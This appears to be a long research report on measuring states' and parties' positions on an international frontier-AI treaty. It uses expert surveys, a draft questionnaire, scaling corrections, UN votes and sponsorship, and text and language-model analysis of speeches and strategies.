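The 2019 survey covered every party that had won at least 3% of the vote in the last national election or a seat in the national or European parliament. Most scales run from 0 to 10, with a label at each end. On economic issues, 0 means extreme left and 10 extreme right, and experts are told that parties on the left want government to play an active role in the economy. The scale for European integration has seven labeled points, from "strongly opposed" to "strongly in favor". Experts also rate how important European integration is to each party, how divided the party is over it and how blurry its position is.

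The organisers then average the experts' answers for each party. They also publish the individual answers, so other researchers can calculate how much the experts disagreed.

### What disagreement among experts means

Suppose four experts place a government's preferred treaty depth at 2, 3, 3 and 4, and four others place a second government at 0, 0, 6 and 6. Both averages are 3, but the standard deviation is about 0.7 for the first government and 3 for the second.

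With a status quo of 0, an ideal point of 3 means a limit of 6, which reasonably summarises what experts believe about the first government. But half of the experts think the second government would accept no treaty, and the other half think it would accept anything on the scale, so none of them thinks its limit is 6. A modeller can avoid giving it that limit by running the forecast many times, each time with a different expert's answer, and reporting the range of results.

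Experts may disagree about a government's position because they know too little, because they read the question differently, or because the position is unclear. Rovny and colleagues suggest that the wide spread in experts' economic placements of radical right parties may reflect deliberate ambiguity by the parties. If experts' errors are random, surveying four times as many will halve the error in the average, but adding experts won't reveal a settled position if the government hasn't made up its mind.

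Researchers also check expert surveys against other evidence, especially party manifestos. The main source of manifesto data is the Manifesto Project, whose coders assign each statement in a manifesto to a policy category. *How Green Is Your Manifesto?* (2026) describes a trade-off between experts' knowledge of the context and the written commitments that manifesto codes rest on. Both kinds of data are expensive and come out only in periodic waves. In 2007, four of the Chapel Hill organisers compared their survey's placements of parties on European integration with manifesto codes and other surveys, and found broad agreement, though the manifesto codes fitted less well.

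More recent checks use language models. Bol and Bono (2025), in *Can ChatGPT accurately identify the position of parties?*, had ChatGPT and a group of French experts place the same parties at the time of the 2024 European election. Their answers were close on prominent issues such as immigration and European integration, but further apart on less prominent ones such as asylum policy. The agreement is only weak support for the experts, since ChatGPT may have been trained on earlier Chapel Hill results. Placements on frontier AI may also be less reliable, because it is still one of the less prominent issues in most countries.

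### A quick survey on a new foreign-policy question

The main waves of the Chapel Hill Expert Survey come about five years apart, which is far too slow for AI. But the organisers have also run smaller surveys in between, including one described in *Chapel Hill Expert Survey 2017* (Bakker, Hooghe and colleagues, 2018) and another in 2023 on Russia's war against Ukraine.

The Ukraine survey is the better precedent because it covered foreign policy and questions that had hardly existed two years earlier. *Chapel Hill Expert Survey 2023* (Bakker, Hooghe and colleagues, 2023) reports that 217 experts placed 274 parties in 30 countries between April and June 2023. The second version of the codebook is dated September, so the exercise took about half a year. The survey averaged only about seven experts per country, roughly a third of the 2024 figure.

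Six questions dealt with the war. Experts rated each party's support over the past three months for admitting Ukrainian refugees, sending weapons, accepting higher energy costs caused by sanctions, and EU membership for Ukraine. They also placed parties on ties with the Kremlin and on how European countries should deal with Russia.

The energy question is a particularly good model for questions about AI because it includes a trade-off. Almost any party can say it supports Ukraine, just as almost any government can say it supports AI safety. Asking what a government would give up is more likely to separate those that would join a demanding treaty from those that would only praise one.

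The question on relations with Russia puts more investment in defence at one end of the scale and more trade and diplomacy at the other, so experts have no good place to put a party that might want both or neither. A question that set AI safety against access to AI would have the same problem, since Kenya and many other countries want both.

Experts assessing positions on the war could also draw on votes and speeches, because by April 2023 European parliaments had been arguing about weapons and refugees for more than a year. Few parliaments have debated an international duty to test frontier models, so experts would have less of this evidence to use.

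### What is known about parties and AI

Researchers have much less data on parties' positions on AI than on their positions on the economy or European integration. Güttel's *Dimensions of Digital Futures* notes that prominent datasets on party politics do not account for digitalisation and AI, but it was written before the 2024 Chapel Hill data came out. Rovny and colleagues, who present the 2024 data, discuss new questions on judicial independence and limits on executive power but report no party positions on AI.

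Anne Goldmann and Kristina Weissenbach found in *New Issue, Old Topics?* (2025) that AI was not a prominent campaign issue in the 2024 European elections. They read manifestos from European parties and from national parties in Germany, France, Spain, Italy and Poland, and interviewed members of the European Parliament. Parties on the left focused on regulation and social effects, while those on the right emphasised economic opportunity. Nearly everyone endorsed ethical, transparent and human-centred AI. In Britain's general election the same year, AI featured prominently in the manifestos and the parties' policies differed, according to The Loop's *If you care about AI, this is who you should vote for*. So even within Europe, experts would have much more material to judge from in some countries than in others.

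The largest study, *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026), collected about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026 and used a language model to identify 5,317 about AI and work. The model also coded whether each of these speeches treated AI as a threat or an opportunity and what response it proposed. The model's classification of whether a speech was about AI and work matched the lead human coder's in 97.8% of 538 cases.

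Of the proposed responses, 55.2% were about investing in AI and helping people adopt it, and 21.8% were about regulating or restricting it. Chueri and Törnberg place party families on an "enablement–regulation" axis. Conservative, liberal, Christian democratic and radical right parties are near the enabling end, and the radical left is at the regulating end. Social democrats lean towards enabling, and greens split about evenly. Parties in government were somewhat keener on adoption than parties in opposition, after controlling for party family, country and year.

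Evidence from the autumn suggests that this axis is a misleading substitute for states' positions on a treaty. Chueri and Törnberg found that speeches in the United States, Canada and Germany leaned strongly towards presenting AI as an opportunity for work. Canada and Germany then endorsed the Norwegian-Finnish call for control of frontier models, while the United States rejected global rules. A government can want both more AI in its factories and stricter tests on the most powerful models. Koenig (2025), in *AI in party competition*, asks whether parties' disagreements over AI follow existing lines of conflict, and the answer may well differ between employment and international security.

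### From parties to a government

Even with good data on parties, a forecaster still has to derive a position for the state. The simplest method is to average the positions of the parties in government. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) does this with Chapel Hill scores for two Czech electoral alliances, giving each member party equal weight. Other researchers weight parties by their seats, assuming that larger parties have more influence.

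Suppose one party in a coalition holds 60% of its seats and has an ideal treaty depth of 3, while another holds 40% and has an ideal depth of 7. Their seat-weighted average is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 7 = 4.6. If the status quo were 0 and the coalition behaved like a single actor with an ideal depth of 4.6, it would accept any treaty up to depth 9.2.

But if either party can block the treaty, the coalition's limit is the lower of the two parties' limits rather than their average. The first party accepts nothing deeper than 6 and the second would accept anything on the scale, so the coalition's limit is 6. It would still be 6 if the first party had only 10% of the seats, as long as it kept its veto.

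The average may still help estimate which treaty the coalition would propose. A modeller could use 4.6 for what the government asks for and 6 for what it can accept. Coalition agreements and the division of ministries help show who has a veto. A small party that holds the digital ministry may decide the government's position on AI, or a larger party that cares more about taxes may leave the matter to it.

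Negotiations can outlast a government, so placements of opposition parties are also useful. They give a first estimate of how an election would change the country's position. That estimate calls for some caution, because the finding on governing parties suggests that a party that demands strict rules in opposition may become more relaxed about AI once in office.

This method doesn't work well for the two countries that matter most. A single party governs China, so placing the Communist Party is the same task as placing the government, and no rival party's position could help to explain what the state will accept. Ministries, the military and the leadership may disagree with one another, but few outsiders can observe their disagreements.

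In the United States, a president can hold a position that many members of the same party do not share. Republicans in Congress include co-sponsors of a bipartisan draft on AI regulation and people who want no regulation at all, so the party's average position is a poor guide to what the president would sign. Experts need to place the president directly, and separately place the senators whose votes would decide ratification. The Latin American branch of the Chapel Hill Expert Survey already places presidents, along with 112 parties, in twelve countries.

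### A draft questionnaire on frontier AI

An expert survey could place governments on the five questions for which earlier evidence from speeches and declarations allowed a rough comparison. The experts would specialize in a country's technology and foreign policy rather than in its parties. They would read this instruction: "Thinking about the past three months, where did the government stand on each measure, if it bound this country as well as others?" The final clause matters because governments often support duties that would fall mainly on someone else.

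| Measure | 0 means the government | 10 means the government |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Opposes any international duty to test frontier models | Strongly favours a duty to pass independent tests before any release |
| Incident reporting | Opposes any international duty to report AI incidents | Strongly favours a duty to report every serious incident to all parties within days |
| Limits on training or capability | Opposes any international limit | Strongly favours a ban on training above an agreed threshold without international consent |
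| Inspection | Opposes any access for international inspectors | Strongly favours inspections of developers and computing sites at short notice |
| UN role | Opposes any UN role in governing frontier AI | Strongly favours a UN body that can adopt binding rules |

After each placement, experts would answer two more questions on a scale from 0 to 10. They would rate salience by answering "How important is this measure to the government, compared with its other foreign-policy goals?", where 0 means not important at all and 10 means extremely important. They would rate their own certainty by answering "How certain are you of your placement?", where 0 means a guess and 10 means complete certainty.

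Researchers could weight each expert's placement by the certainty the expert reports. If one expert places a government at 3 with a certainty of 9, and another places it at 7 with a certainty of 3, the plain average is 5 and the weighted average is 4. With a status quo of 0, using the weighted average lowers the maximum treaty depth the government would accept from 10 to 8. Confident experts are not always right, so researchers should report both averages.

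A researcher might want to fill two gaps in the draft. It has no item on chip controls, which the researcher would need to study a package like the one A accepted in the earlier example. It also measures what governments want, so the modeller has to work out what they would accept. To estimate that limit directly, the researcher could ask experts how far a government would go if the United States and China both accepted the same duty. If the experts placed a government's ideal point at 3 but its limit at 4, the modeller would know that the usual rule's limit of 6 was too high for that government.

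Researchers would also need to check whether governments' positions on the five items are correlated. A single scale of depth is enough if governments that favour inspections also favour testing and limits; otherwise the forecast needs more dimensions. These correlations can change over time. In the Chapel Hill data, the correlation between European parties' positions on European integration and on immigration rose from 0.31 in 2014 to 0.53 in 2024, while the correlation between integration and economic left-right fell to about zero.

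Recruiting enough experts may be the hardest part. Ten experts for each of 20 states would mean 200 completed surveys, close to the number in the Ukraine wave. At the 2019 response rate, the organisers would have to contact about 860 people, or 43 per state. Europe has many political scientists who study parties, but there probably aren't 43 people in each state who know their government's position on inspecting AI developers.

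### When experts use the scale differently

An expert in Norway and an expert in India might both give their government a 5, with the Norwegian meaning ordinary caution and the Indian a major concession. Averaging scores from more experts in the same country won't correct this if they all interpret the scale the same way.

Anchoring vignettes, a method the political scientist Gary King and colleagues set out in 2004, are one way to correct for differences in how experts use a rating scale. Each expert rates the same short descriptions of imaginary cases as well as the real one, and researchers use the ratings of the imaginary cases to adjust for those differences. A survey on AI could include two imaginary governments, one that would accept a duty to report serious incidents but no outside testing, and another that would accept independent tests and scheduled inspections.

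Suppose the Norwegian expert places the two imaginary governments at 2 and 8, while the Indian expert places them at 4 and 7 and India at 5. On the Indian expert's scale, India is a third of the way from the first government to the second. A third of the way from 2 to 8 is 4, so India's position on the Norwegian expert's scale is 4.

Vignettes about imaginary governments work only if experts understand the descriptions in the same way and judge those governments by the same standard as real ones. The 2010 Chapel Hill survey included vignettes, and experts from different countries placed the imaginary parties similarly on economic left-right, which supports comparing the survey's economic scores across borders. Experts may agree less on frontier AI, since they have had only a few years to think about AI inspections, compared with decades to settle what "left" and "right" mean.

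Aldrich-McKelvey scaling is an alternative that needs no imaginary cases. John Aldrich and Richard McKelvey developed it in 1977 to compare how American voters placed presidential candidates. It assumes that every expert sees the same true positions but may shift the scale up or down and stretch or squeeze it. If *z*ⱼ is the true position of government *j*, expert *i* reports *r*ᵢⱼ = *a*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ*z*ⱼ plus random error, where *a*ᵢ is the shift and *b*ᵢ the stretch. The method estimates the positions, shifts and stretches that best fit all the answers.

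Suppose one expert places three governments at 2, 4 and 8, and another places them at 4, 5 and 7. The second expert's scores are exactly 3 plus half of the first's, so the two agree on the governments' order and relative spacing, even though they give each government a different score.

The method requires experts to rate some of the same cases. Chapel Hill experts normally rate only the parties of their own country, so a Spanish and a Swedish expert have no ratings of the same party to compare. A survey of governments could easily fix this by having every expert also rate the United States and China.

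Aldrich-McKelvey scaling recovers positions relative to one another, but it has no natural zero. This is a problem for treaty forecasts because a government's acceptance range depends on its distance from the status quo. Experts should therefore place the status quo too. In the example, the first expert would put it at 0 and the second at 3. The government that the second expert places at 5 is 2 steps from the status quo, so it accepts a treaty up to 7 on that expert's scale. This matches the first expert's answers, since 7 on the second expert's scale is 8 on the first's. If the modeller had assumed that the status quo was also at 0 on the second expert's scale, the limit would have come out as 10.

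Experts might also find it easier to compare governments than to score them. Attia and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, cite research going back to 1927 which found that people's comparisons are steadier than their absolute ratings. They found a similar pattern in seven language models, which they tested on how much eight Japanese and South Korean parties emphasised ten issues in their manifestos. The models correctly picked the party that emphasised an issue most 58.1% of the time, against 22.2% for the best fixed guess. When placing one party on a four-level scale, they were right only 22.4% of the time, while always choosing the lowest level would have scored 37.9%.

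The models included Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, which are much weaker than the best models available now, and the study measured emphasis rather than position. It still illustrates a limit of comparisons. A reliable ranking of governments would identify the least willing one, which sets the limit for a treaty that needs everyone, but it would not show whether that limit was at 2 or at 6.

### Three ways to place an international body

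Researchers can treat an international body as an actor with its own views, as EU scholars have long done with the European Commission. The Decision-making in the European Union datasets contain experts' estimates of where the Commission, the European Parliament and each member state stood on disputed parts of EU laws, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. A separate project on the talks over an EU constitution in the early 2000s also included the Commission alongside the governments. This approach suits bodies with permanent staff and some independence, because their leaders can want something that few of their member states want.

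The voting rule may be a better guide to the position of a body whose members make its decisions. Suppose five members have ideal points at 1, 4, 7, 8 and 9, and the status quo is 0. Under majority rule, the likely result is the median member's position, 7. Under consensus, the body can go no further than 2, because the member at 1 would prefer the status quo to anything deeper. If four of the five votes are needed, the result should fall between 4 and 8, depending on who makes the proposals. Neither majority rule nor consensus leads to the average of the five ideal points, which is 5.8.

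A body's founding text also limits its position, whatever its staff or members want. Coders could read the text and score the body's powers on the same five items used for governments. The UN's scientific panel on AI, which can only assess evidence, would score close to 0 on nearly all of them. An agency that may visit computing sites only by invitation might score 3 on inspection. A director who favoured surprise visits could score 8 as an individual, but the agency's score would stay at 3 until states amended its mandate.

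### The Secretary-General, the General Assembly and a body that does not yet exist

The UN Secretary-General is best treated as an actor, because the UN Charter forbids him to take instructions from governments and his office gives him a public voice and the right to bring threats to peace before the Security Council. Experts would have plenty of evidence on António Guterres, who called in November for a framework with coordinated testing and independent oversight. They might still score him differently on testing. An expert who focuses on the oversight might choose 7, while one who notices that his envoy ruled out a treaty might choose 3, since the item is about a binding duty.

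Any such score would also go out of date when Guterres leaves office. His successor needs a recommendation from the Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto a candidate. This probably favours candidates whose views on AI both governments can tolerate, but experts would still have to place the new Secretary-General separately.

The General Assembly has no leader who can hold a position on its behalf, so placing it starts with its voting rule. Each member has one vote, and important questions require two-thirds of those voting. If states voted on how strict AI rules should be, the outcome would depend mostly on countries without frontier developers, because they are the great majority. But the Assembly often seeks consensus, as it did when it set up the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue without a vote. When it does, a model that assumes majority voting would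 overestimate how strict the Assembly's rules would be.

The Assembly can only make recommendations on this subject, so researchers should give it one score for what it might recommend and a separate score of 0 for what it can require of states.

An institution that does not yet exist, such as the one in the Norwegian-Finnish call, has no staff to interview and no record of decisions. Experts who gave it a single score would be guessing about its design. They could more usefully place several possible versions, each with a stated membership, voting rule and mandate. With the same five members, a version that decides by majority would score 7, and one that requires consensus would score 2 or below.

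States will make the same calculation before they join. The member at 1 would lose 6 from a binding rule at depth 7 and only 1 from having no rule, so it would refuse to join a body that could impose such rules by majority. It might join a body that works by consensus, but that would limit the others to a depth of 2. Without it, the remaining members would be at 4, 7, 8 and 9, and could go as deep as 8 even under consensus. A survey that covers only testing and inspections would miss this part of the negotiation. Governments' specialists should also place each government's position on how the new body would take decisions, on a scale from consensus to binding majority votes.

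## What can UN votes, speeches and policy documents add to surveys?

A survey of experts measures what specialists believe about governments. Governments also leave their own records when they vote at the United Nations, sponsor resolutions, give speeches and publish strategies, and political scientists have used all of these to place governments' positions on a scale. The records are cheap to collect, go back decades and cover countries where a survey might find only two or three experts. But few of them deal directly with binding duties on frontier AI.

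### Positions from votes

The most widely used estimates of states' positions come from *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data* (Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten, 2017). The paper uses General Assembly votes from 1946 to 2012 to place states on a single line, and it allows their positions to change over time.

In a model of this kind, each state has some resistance *z* to each resolution:

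*z* = *b* × *p* + *e*

Here *p* is the state's position on the line, *b* is how strongly the resolution divides states along that line, and *e* is random error, which covers everything else that affects the vote. Each resolution also has two cut points, *c*₁ and *c*₂. A state votes yes if its resistance is below *c*₁, abstains if it is between the two, and votes no if it is above *c*₂. If the errors follow a standard normal distribution, whose cumulative probability is Φ, the chances of each vote are:

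- yes: Φ(*c*₁ − *bp*)
- abstain: Φ(*c*₂ − *bp*) − Φ(*c*₁ − *bp*)
- no: 1 − Φ(*c*₂ − *bp*)

Suppose *b* is 1 and the cut points are 0 and 1. A state at −1 has an 84% chance of voting yes, a 14% chance of abstaining and a 2% chance of voting no. For a state at 2, the chances of yes and no are reversed. A state at 0.5, halfway between the cut points, is most likely to abstain (38%). In practice, researchers know only the votes, so they use a computer to search for the positions, cut points and values of *b* that best explain them.

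Simpler measures count how often two states vote the same way, but the result depends on which issues the Assembly votes on. Suppose two states agree on every development resolution and disagree on every Middle East resolution. In a year with 20 of each, they agree half the time. If the next year has 10 on development and 30 on the Middle East, they agree only a quarter of the time, though neither has changed its position on either issue.

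Bailey and colleagues deal with this by using resolutions that the Assembly votes on repeatedly. When a resolution's content stays the same, they keep its cut points and its value of *b* the same from year to year. If a state then moves from yes to abstaining, they attribute the move to a change in the state's position rather than in the agenda.

They interpret a state's position on the line as its stance toward the US-led liberal order. In *A two-dimensional analysis of seventy years of United Nations voting*, Bailey and Voeten (2018) found a stable second dimension only from the mid-1960s to the mid-1980s, when it reflected conflict between the global North and South. At other times, the second dimension was sometimes important but neither stable nor easy to interpret. Bailey and Voeten recommend the single line for most purposes, but suggest that researchers studying a specific issue,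 such as arms control, may need estimates tailored to it.

AI probably needs them too. Norway, Germany and Canada have all endorsed the Norwegian-Finnish call, while the US government rejects global rules. A forecaster who relied on the general line would expect the three to share the American view of international control, because Western states mostly fall on the same side of that line as the United States.

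### The recorded votes on AI

Estimates of states' positions based only on AI resolutions would rest on few votes. A resolution usually goes to one of the General Assembly's committees, where every member state can vote, before it reaches the full Assembly. The First Committee deals with disarmament and security, and the Second Committee with economic and development questions.

The table shows six votes from 2024 to 2026. The 2024 figures come from the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*, the December 2025 figures from its *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), and the February 2026 result from its *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided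 vote* (2026) reports the November 2026 count from a UN press release.

| Date | Subject | Body | Yes–no–abstain | Voted no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2024 | AI in the military domain | First Committee | 165–2–6 | North Korea, Russia |
| Dec 2025 | AI in the military domain | Full Assembly | 167–5–5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| Dec 2025 | Lethal autonomous weapons | Full Assembly | 164–6–7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
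| Dec 2025 | AI in nuclear command systems | Full Assembly | 118–9–44 | Argentina, Burundi, Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United Kingdom, United States |
| Feb 2026 | Appointing the scientific panel on AI | Full Assembly | 117–2–2 | Paraguay, United States |
| Nov 2026 | Russian draft on the UN's role in civilian AI | Second Committee | 79–57–47 | 57 states, including Canada, Japan, Norway, Paraguay, Switzerland, United Kingdom, United States |

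Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* reports 42 abstentions in the last vote, not 47, but the same numbers for and against. The full Assembly is due to consider the Russian draft in December.

Support for UN resolutions on autonomous weapons has been high for several years. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) reports a First Committee vote of 161 to 3, with 13 abstentions. A month later, 166 states voted for the resolution in the full Assembly, up from 152 in 2023, according to the post *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*.

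### What the votes were about

Most of these votes concern military uses, which the UN's panel and dialogue on AI exclude. Russia voted against all the military texts in the table but, as Newsday reports, voted for the scientific panel. It then wrote the November 2026 draft, which excludes military AI. Russia seems to want the UN involved in civilian AI but not in restricting its weapons.

A single scale from less to more support for AI rules cannot explain this pattern, even for only three countries. If the United States is at one end, Russia should be closer to it than Paraguay is, because Russia joined it in opposing the military texts and Paraguay didn't. But Paraguay also joined it in opposing the panel, which Russia didn't, so Paraguay should be closer. A model could treat one of these votes as random error, but a second dimension is a better explanation because Russia has repeatedly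 voted differently on military and civilian AI.

The American objections are mostly about the UN. Before the panel vote, the US representative called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States voted for a similar resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed the 2025 one, saying it risked leading to a "global governance regime". The 2024 text asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views, while the 2025 text set up informal exchanges in Geneva, so a modeller couldn't treat the two as the same resolution. Still, the American explanation suggests that the government's attitude had also changed.

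The nuclear vote shows that a vote against a resolution can be misleading. The resolution demanded human control over nuclear command systems until states eliminate nuclear weapons. The United States voted against it, although Biden and Xi had affirmed a year earlier that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. France and the United Kingdom also voted against it, but neither opposed the broader text on military AI. These governments may have objected to the language on disarmament, or to the Assembly making demands about their arsenals, rather than to human control.

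In the Second Committee, Norway and the United States both voted against the Russian draft, two months after Norway launched the call for control of frontier models. Ireland, speaking for the EU, complained that the draft was an attempt to influence a separate UN digital process before states had discussed it properly. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. The United States said the text favoured particular technologies. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secure funding to take part in the next Global Dialogue.

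This vote would probably affect a statistical estimate more than any other in the table, because it divides states most evenly. A vote of 167 to 5 gives a lot of information about the five but almost none about how the other 167 differ from one another. Unfortunately, many states in this vote objected to something other than AI rules.

The votes are still useful evidence of states' views on the UN's role. For Russia and India, the best evidence had been a BRICS declaration from July 2025. Russia has since put forward its own resolution, and 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) reports that India, Brazil and China voted for it. The United Kingdom had no clear position in the autumn's declarations, but in February its representative urged the panel's members to publish their working procedures so that states could trust their reports.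 That suggests qualified support for at least an advisory UN role.

However, 72 of the Assembly's 193 members neither voted nor abstained on the panel, and their absence could be due to indifference, a small delegation or a wish to avoid offending Washington. None of the six votes was on whether to require developers to test frontier models, admit inspectors or limit training.

### Why consensus reveals little

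Fewer than a third of General Assembly resolutions now go to a vote, according to *Estimating ideal points from UN General Assembly sponsorship data* (Mesquita, Martins and Seabra, 2022). The Assembly adopts most of the rest by consensus, which means only that no state objected strongly enough to ask for a vote. Some states may have wanted the text, while others may have disliked it but seen no point in objecting to a non-binding resolution.

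In the voting model, a consensus text resembles a resolution on which every state votes yes. Any cut point beyond the most reluctant state fits the result, so the result provides no information about how the states differ. For example, the Assembly adopted an American-led resolution on AI in March 2024 and one on closing the gap in access to AI that July, both by consensus. Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence* reports that China was among the 123 co-sponsors of the American-led resolution. A researcher who had only these two results might have concluded that the United States and China agreed on AI governance.

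The scientific panel shows how quickly such an impression can go out of date. The Assembly created it without a vote in August 2025, but less than six months later the United States opposed the appointment of its members. There were signs of disagreement even on the day it was created. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, Iraq's delegate, speaking for the G77 group of developing countries and China, warned others not to mistake the group's flexibility for a compromise on its core priorities.

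When negotiators can act only by consensus, the result may reveal something about the least willing state. In November 2026, countries meeting in Geneva under the convention on inhumane weapons agreed to spend two more years developing a possible accord on autonomous weapons. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that seven countries had proposed starting negotiations, but that opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia weakened the outcome. The result gives a rough idea of what the reluctant governments would tolerate, but much less information about the 164 states that had supported the Assembly's resolution on these weapons a year earlier.

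### Who sponsors a resolution

States can also support a resolution by sponsoring it before any vote, so sponsorship gives researchers evidence on texts that later pass by consensus. Mesquita and colleagues used 2,518 General Assembly drafts from 2009 to 2019. They gave a state 3 points for being an original author of a draft, 2 for joining later but before the last opportunity, 1 for joining at the last opportunity and 0 for not sponsoring it.

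The resulting positions resemble those from votes, with most Western states on one side and most of the global South on the other, but the states at the extremes differ. In the voting data, the United States is at one end and countries such as Syria, Iran and Cuba are at the other. In the sponsorship data, European states are at one end and active members of the G77 and the African Group are at the other, while the United States is near the middle.

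The US government scores near zero because it sponsors few drafts, not because it has become moderate. It sponsored 575 over the period, compared with 588 for Liechtenstein and about 875 for the average state. States that sponsor few drafts score near zero whatever they think of the texts. Mesquita and colleagues therefore suggest that the measure may capture how inclined a state is to work through multilateral bodies. They also acknowledge that a state's UN group predicts its score so well that a new index may add little.

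For AI, the list of a text's sponsors may be more useful. More than 60 delegations co-sponsored the 2024 draft on military AI, which suggests that many governments wanted the discussion. Kommersant lists only four co-sponsors for Russia's 2026 draft (Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua), although 79 states voted for it. Most of its supporters apparently found the text acceptable but did not want to be associated with writing it.

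Sponsor lists need checking against the votes too. The UN library's entry for the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) lists Russia and China as additional sponsors, but Russia voted against the resolution and China abstained. The entry may be wrong, and a researcher who relied on it alone would count Russia as a supporter.

### Speeches in the Assembly and the Security Council

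Speeches let governments choose their own words and decide how much attention to give an issue. Baturo, Dasandi and Mikhaylov (2017), in *Understanding state preferences with text as data*, collected 7,314 speeches that governments gave in the General Assembly's annual debate between 1970 and 2014. They argue that governments face less outside pressure in these speeches than in votes, because the speeches do not lead directly to a decision. They also recognise that governments use the speeches strategically, to shape how others see them.

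The average speech in their collection has 123 sentences. If a leader devotes five of them to AI, the speech as a whole may indicate the country's position on world politics fairly well but reveal very little about its position on AI. The share of sentences about AI could still be a rough measure of the issue's salience, which is hard to get from votes.

The Security Council has few contested votes, so speeches are especially useful there. Bailey, Lee and Voeten's *Estimating State Preferences from United Nations Security Council Speeches* uses a model to compare the language countries use with the language favoured by China and the United States. It finds that China remains isolated, with only a few non-permanent members taking positions close to it. On AI, however, India and Brazil voted with China for the Russian draft. Bailey, Lee and Voeten suggest estimating positions on specific topics,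 but the Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI only in September, so there are few speeches to compare so far.

### Turning a text into a position

The oldest way to identify a position in a text is to have people read it and code each passage. Faveri and Bhasin did this when they marked items in national strategies as present or absent. Human coders can recognise a promise with too many conditions to mean much, but they work slowly and may disagree with each other about a sentence.

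Word-frequency methods are faster. Baturo and colleagues used Wordscores, which starts from reference texts whose positions the researcher sets in advance. They gave the American speech from 2014 a score of +1 and the Russian speech −1. A word that appears twice per 1,000 words in the American speech and eight times per 1,000 in the Russian one gets a score of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6. The position of any other country's speech is the average score of its words. Because most words are common to all the speeches, these averages fall close together near the middle, and researchers usually rescale them to spread them out.

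Wordfish, which Jonathan Slapin and Sven-Oliver Proksch introduced in 2008, needs no reference texts. It assumes that the expected number of times a word appears in a text is exp(*a* + *f* + *d* × *p*), where *a* reflects the length of the text, *f* how common the word is, *d* how strongly its use changes with position, and *p* the position of the text. If *d* is 0.5 for the word "oversight", a text at 1 should use it about 2.7 times as often as an equally long text at −1. The computer estimates all four quantities from the word counts, and the researcher then has to work out what the positions represent.

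Both methods ignore word order and grammar, so they could treat "We support binding inspections" and "We oppose binding inspections" as similar, because the sentences share three of their four words. The methods could also register a difference in vocabulary as a large disagreement, such as when the US government writes "SI" where others write "AI". Researchers can replace "SI" with "AI" before they start, if they notice the problem.

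### Asking a language model

A language model can take the whole sentence into account. A researcher could give it a government's speech and one of the five questions from the draft survey, such as the one on inspection, and ask for a score from 0 to 10 with the passage that supports it. Repeating the request would show whether the score was stable. The model should also have the option of answering that the text takes no position, because otherwise it might give a 5 to a government that had never mentioned inspections.

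Zhumadilov's *How Governments Frame Artificial Intelligence* uses language models to study AI strategies from 86 countries, published between 2017 and 2026. The models identified the frames in each strategy, which are combinations of a problem, its causes, moral judgements and remedies, and how much weight the strategy gave to each frame. Preliminary results suggest that most strategies mix several frames. Building national capacity is the most common emphasis, while concerns about sovereignty and dependence on foreign technology appear mainly in strategies from lower-income countries and middle powers. That fits the priorities many developing countries expressed before the Global Dialogue in July.

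Zhumadilov checked the models' output against human judgement. Such a check can show that a model's interpretation of a document is close to a person's, but not that the document reveals what a government would accept. To test that, researchers would need to compare the model's scores with other evidence, such as expert surveys. Bol and Bono compared ChatGPT with French experts in this way and found closer agreement on prominent issues, but they studied parties rather than governments' positions on AI.

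Researchers often report how closely two sets of scores correlate, but that is not enough for a treaty forecast. Suppose experts place three governments at 1, 2 and 3, and a language model places them at 2, 4 and 6. The scores correlate perfectly. But if the status quo is 0 and each government accepts any treaty at least as close to its position as the status quo, the deepest treaty all three would accept is 2 using the experts' scores and 4 using the model's. A useful validation would therefore also report the average difference between the scores.

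If a speech mentions Washington or Beijing, the model might also base its score on what it learned in training about that government instead of on the speech. Researchers can test for this by removing the names of countries and leaders and seeing whether the scores change.

### A map of 56 national strategies

In *How countries write their AI futures*, Antoine and Chalmers tested whether countries follow an American, European or Chinese model of AI policy. They co-founded x.Machina, an online platform that maps governance documents. They scored the latest national AI strategy from each of 56 countries on ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate, using a method that can match texts with different vocabularies.

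They then drew a map with two axes. The horizontal axis compares the weight a strategy gives to ethics and regulation with the weight it gives to growth and innovation. The vertical axis measures how much the strategy emphasises practical delivery, including public services and data infrastructure. Separately, they grouped the countries by all eight scores and found four clusters.

| Cluster | Some of its members |
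|---|---|
| Balanced (ethics and regulation) | Canada, France, Germany, Malaysia, Mexico, Saudi Arabia, South Korea |
| Growth-oriented (climate and data) | Australia, Bangladesh, Brazil, Denmark, Italy, United Kingdom, United States |
| Balanced (economic and public) | Argentina, China, Estonia, India, Japan, Singapore |
| Low-salience (ethics and regulation) | Cyprus, Finland, Jamaica, Malawi, United Arab Emirates |

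None of the three supposed models matches any of the four clusters. EU members are spread across all four, and the strategies most similar to China's include those of Japan and India. Antoine and Chalmers conclude that the familiar three-way division is a poor guide to what strategies emphasise.

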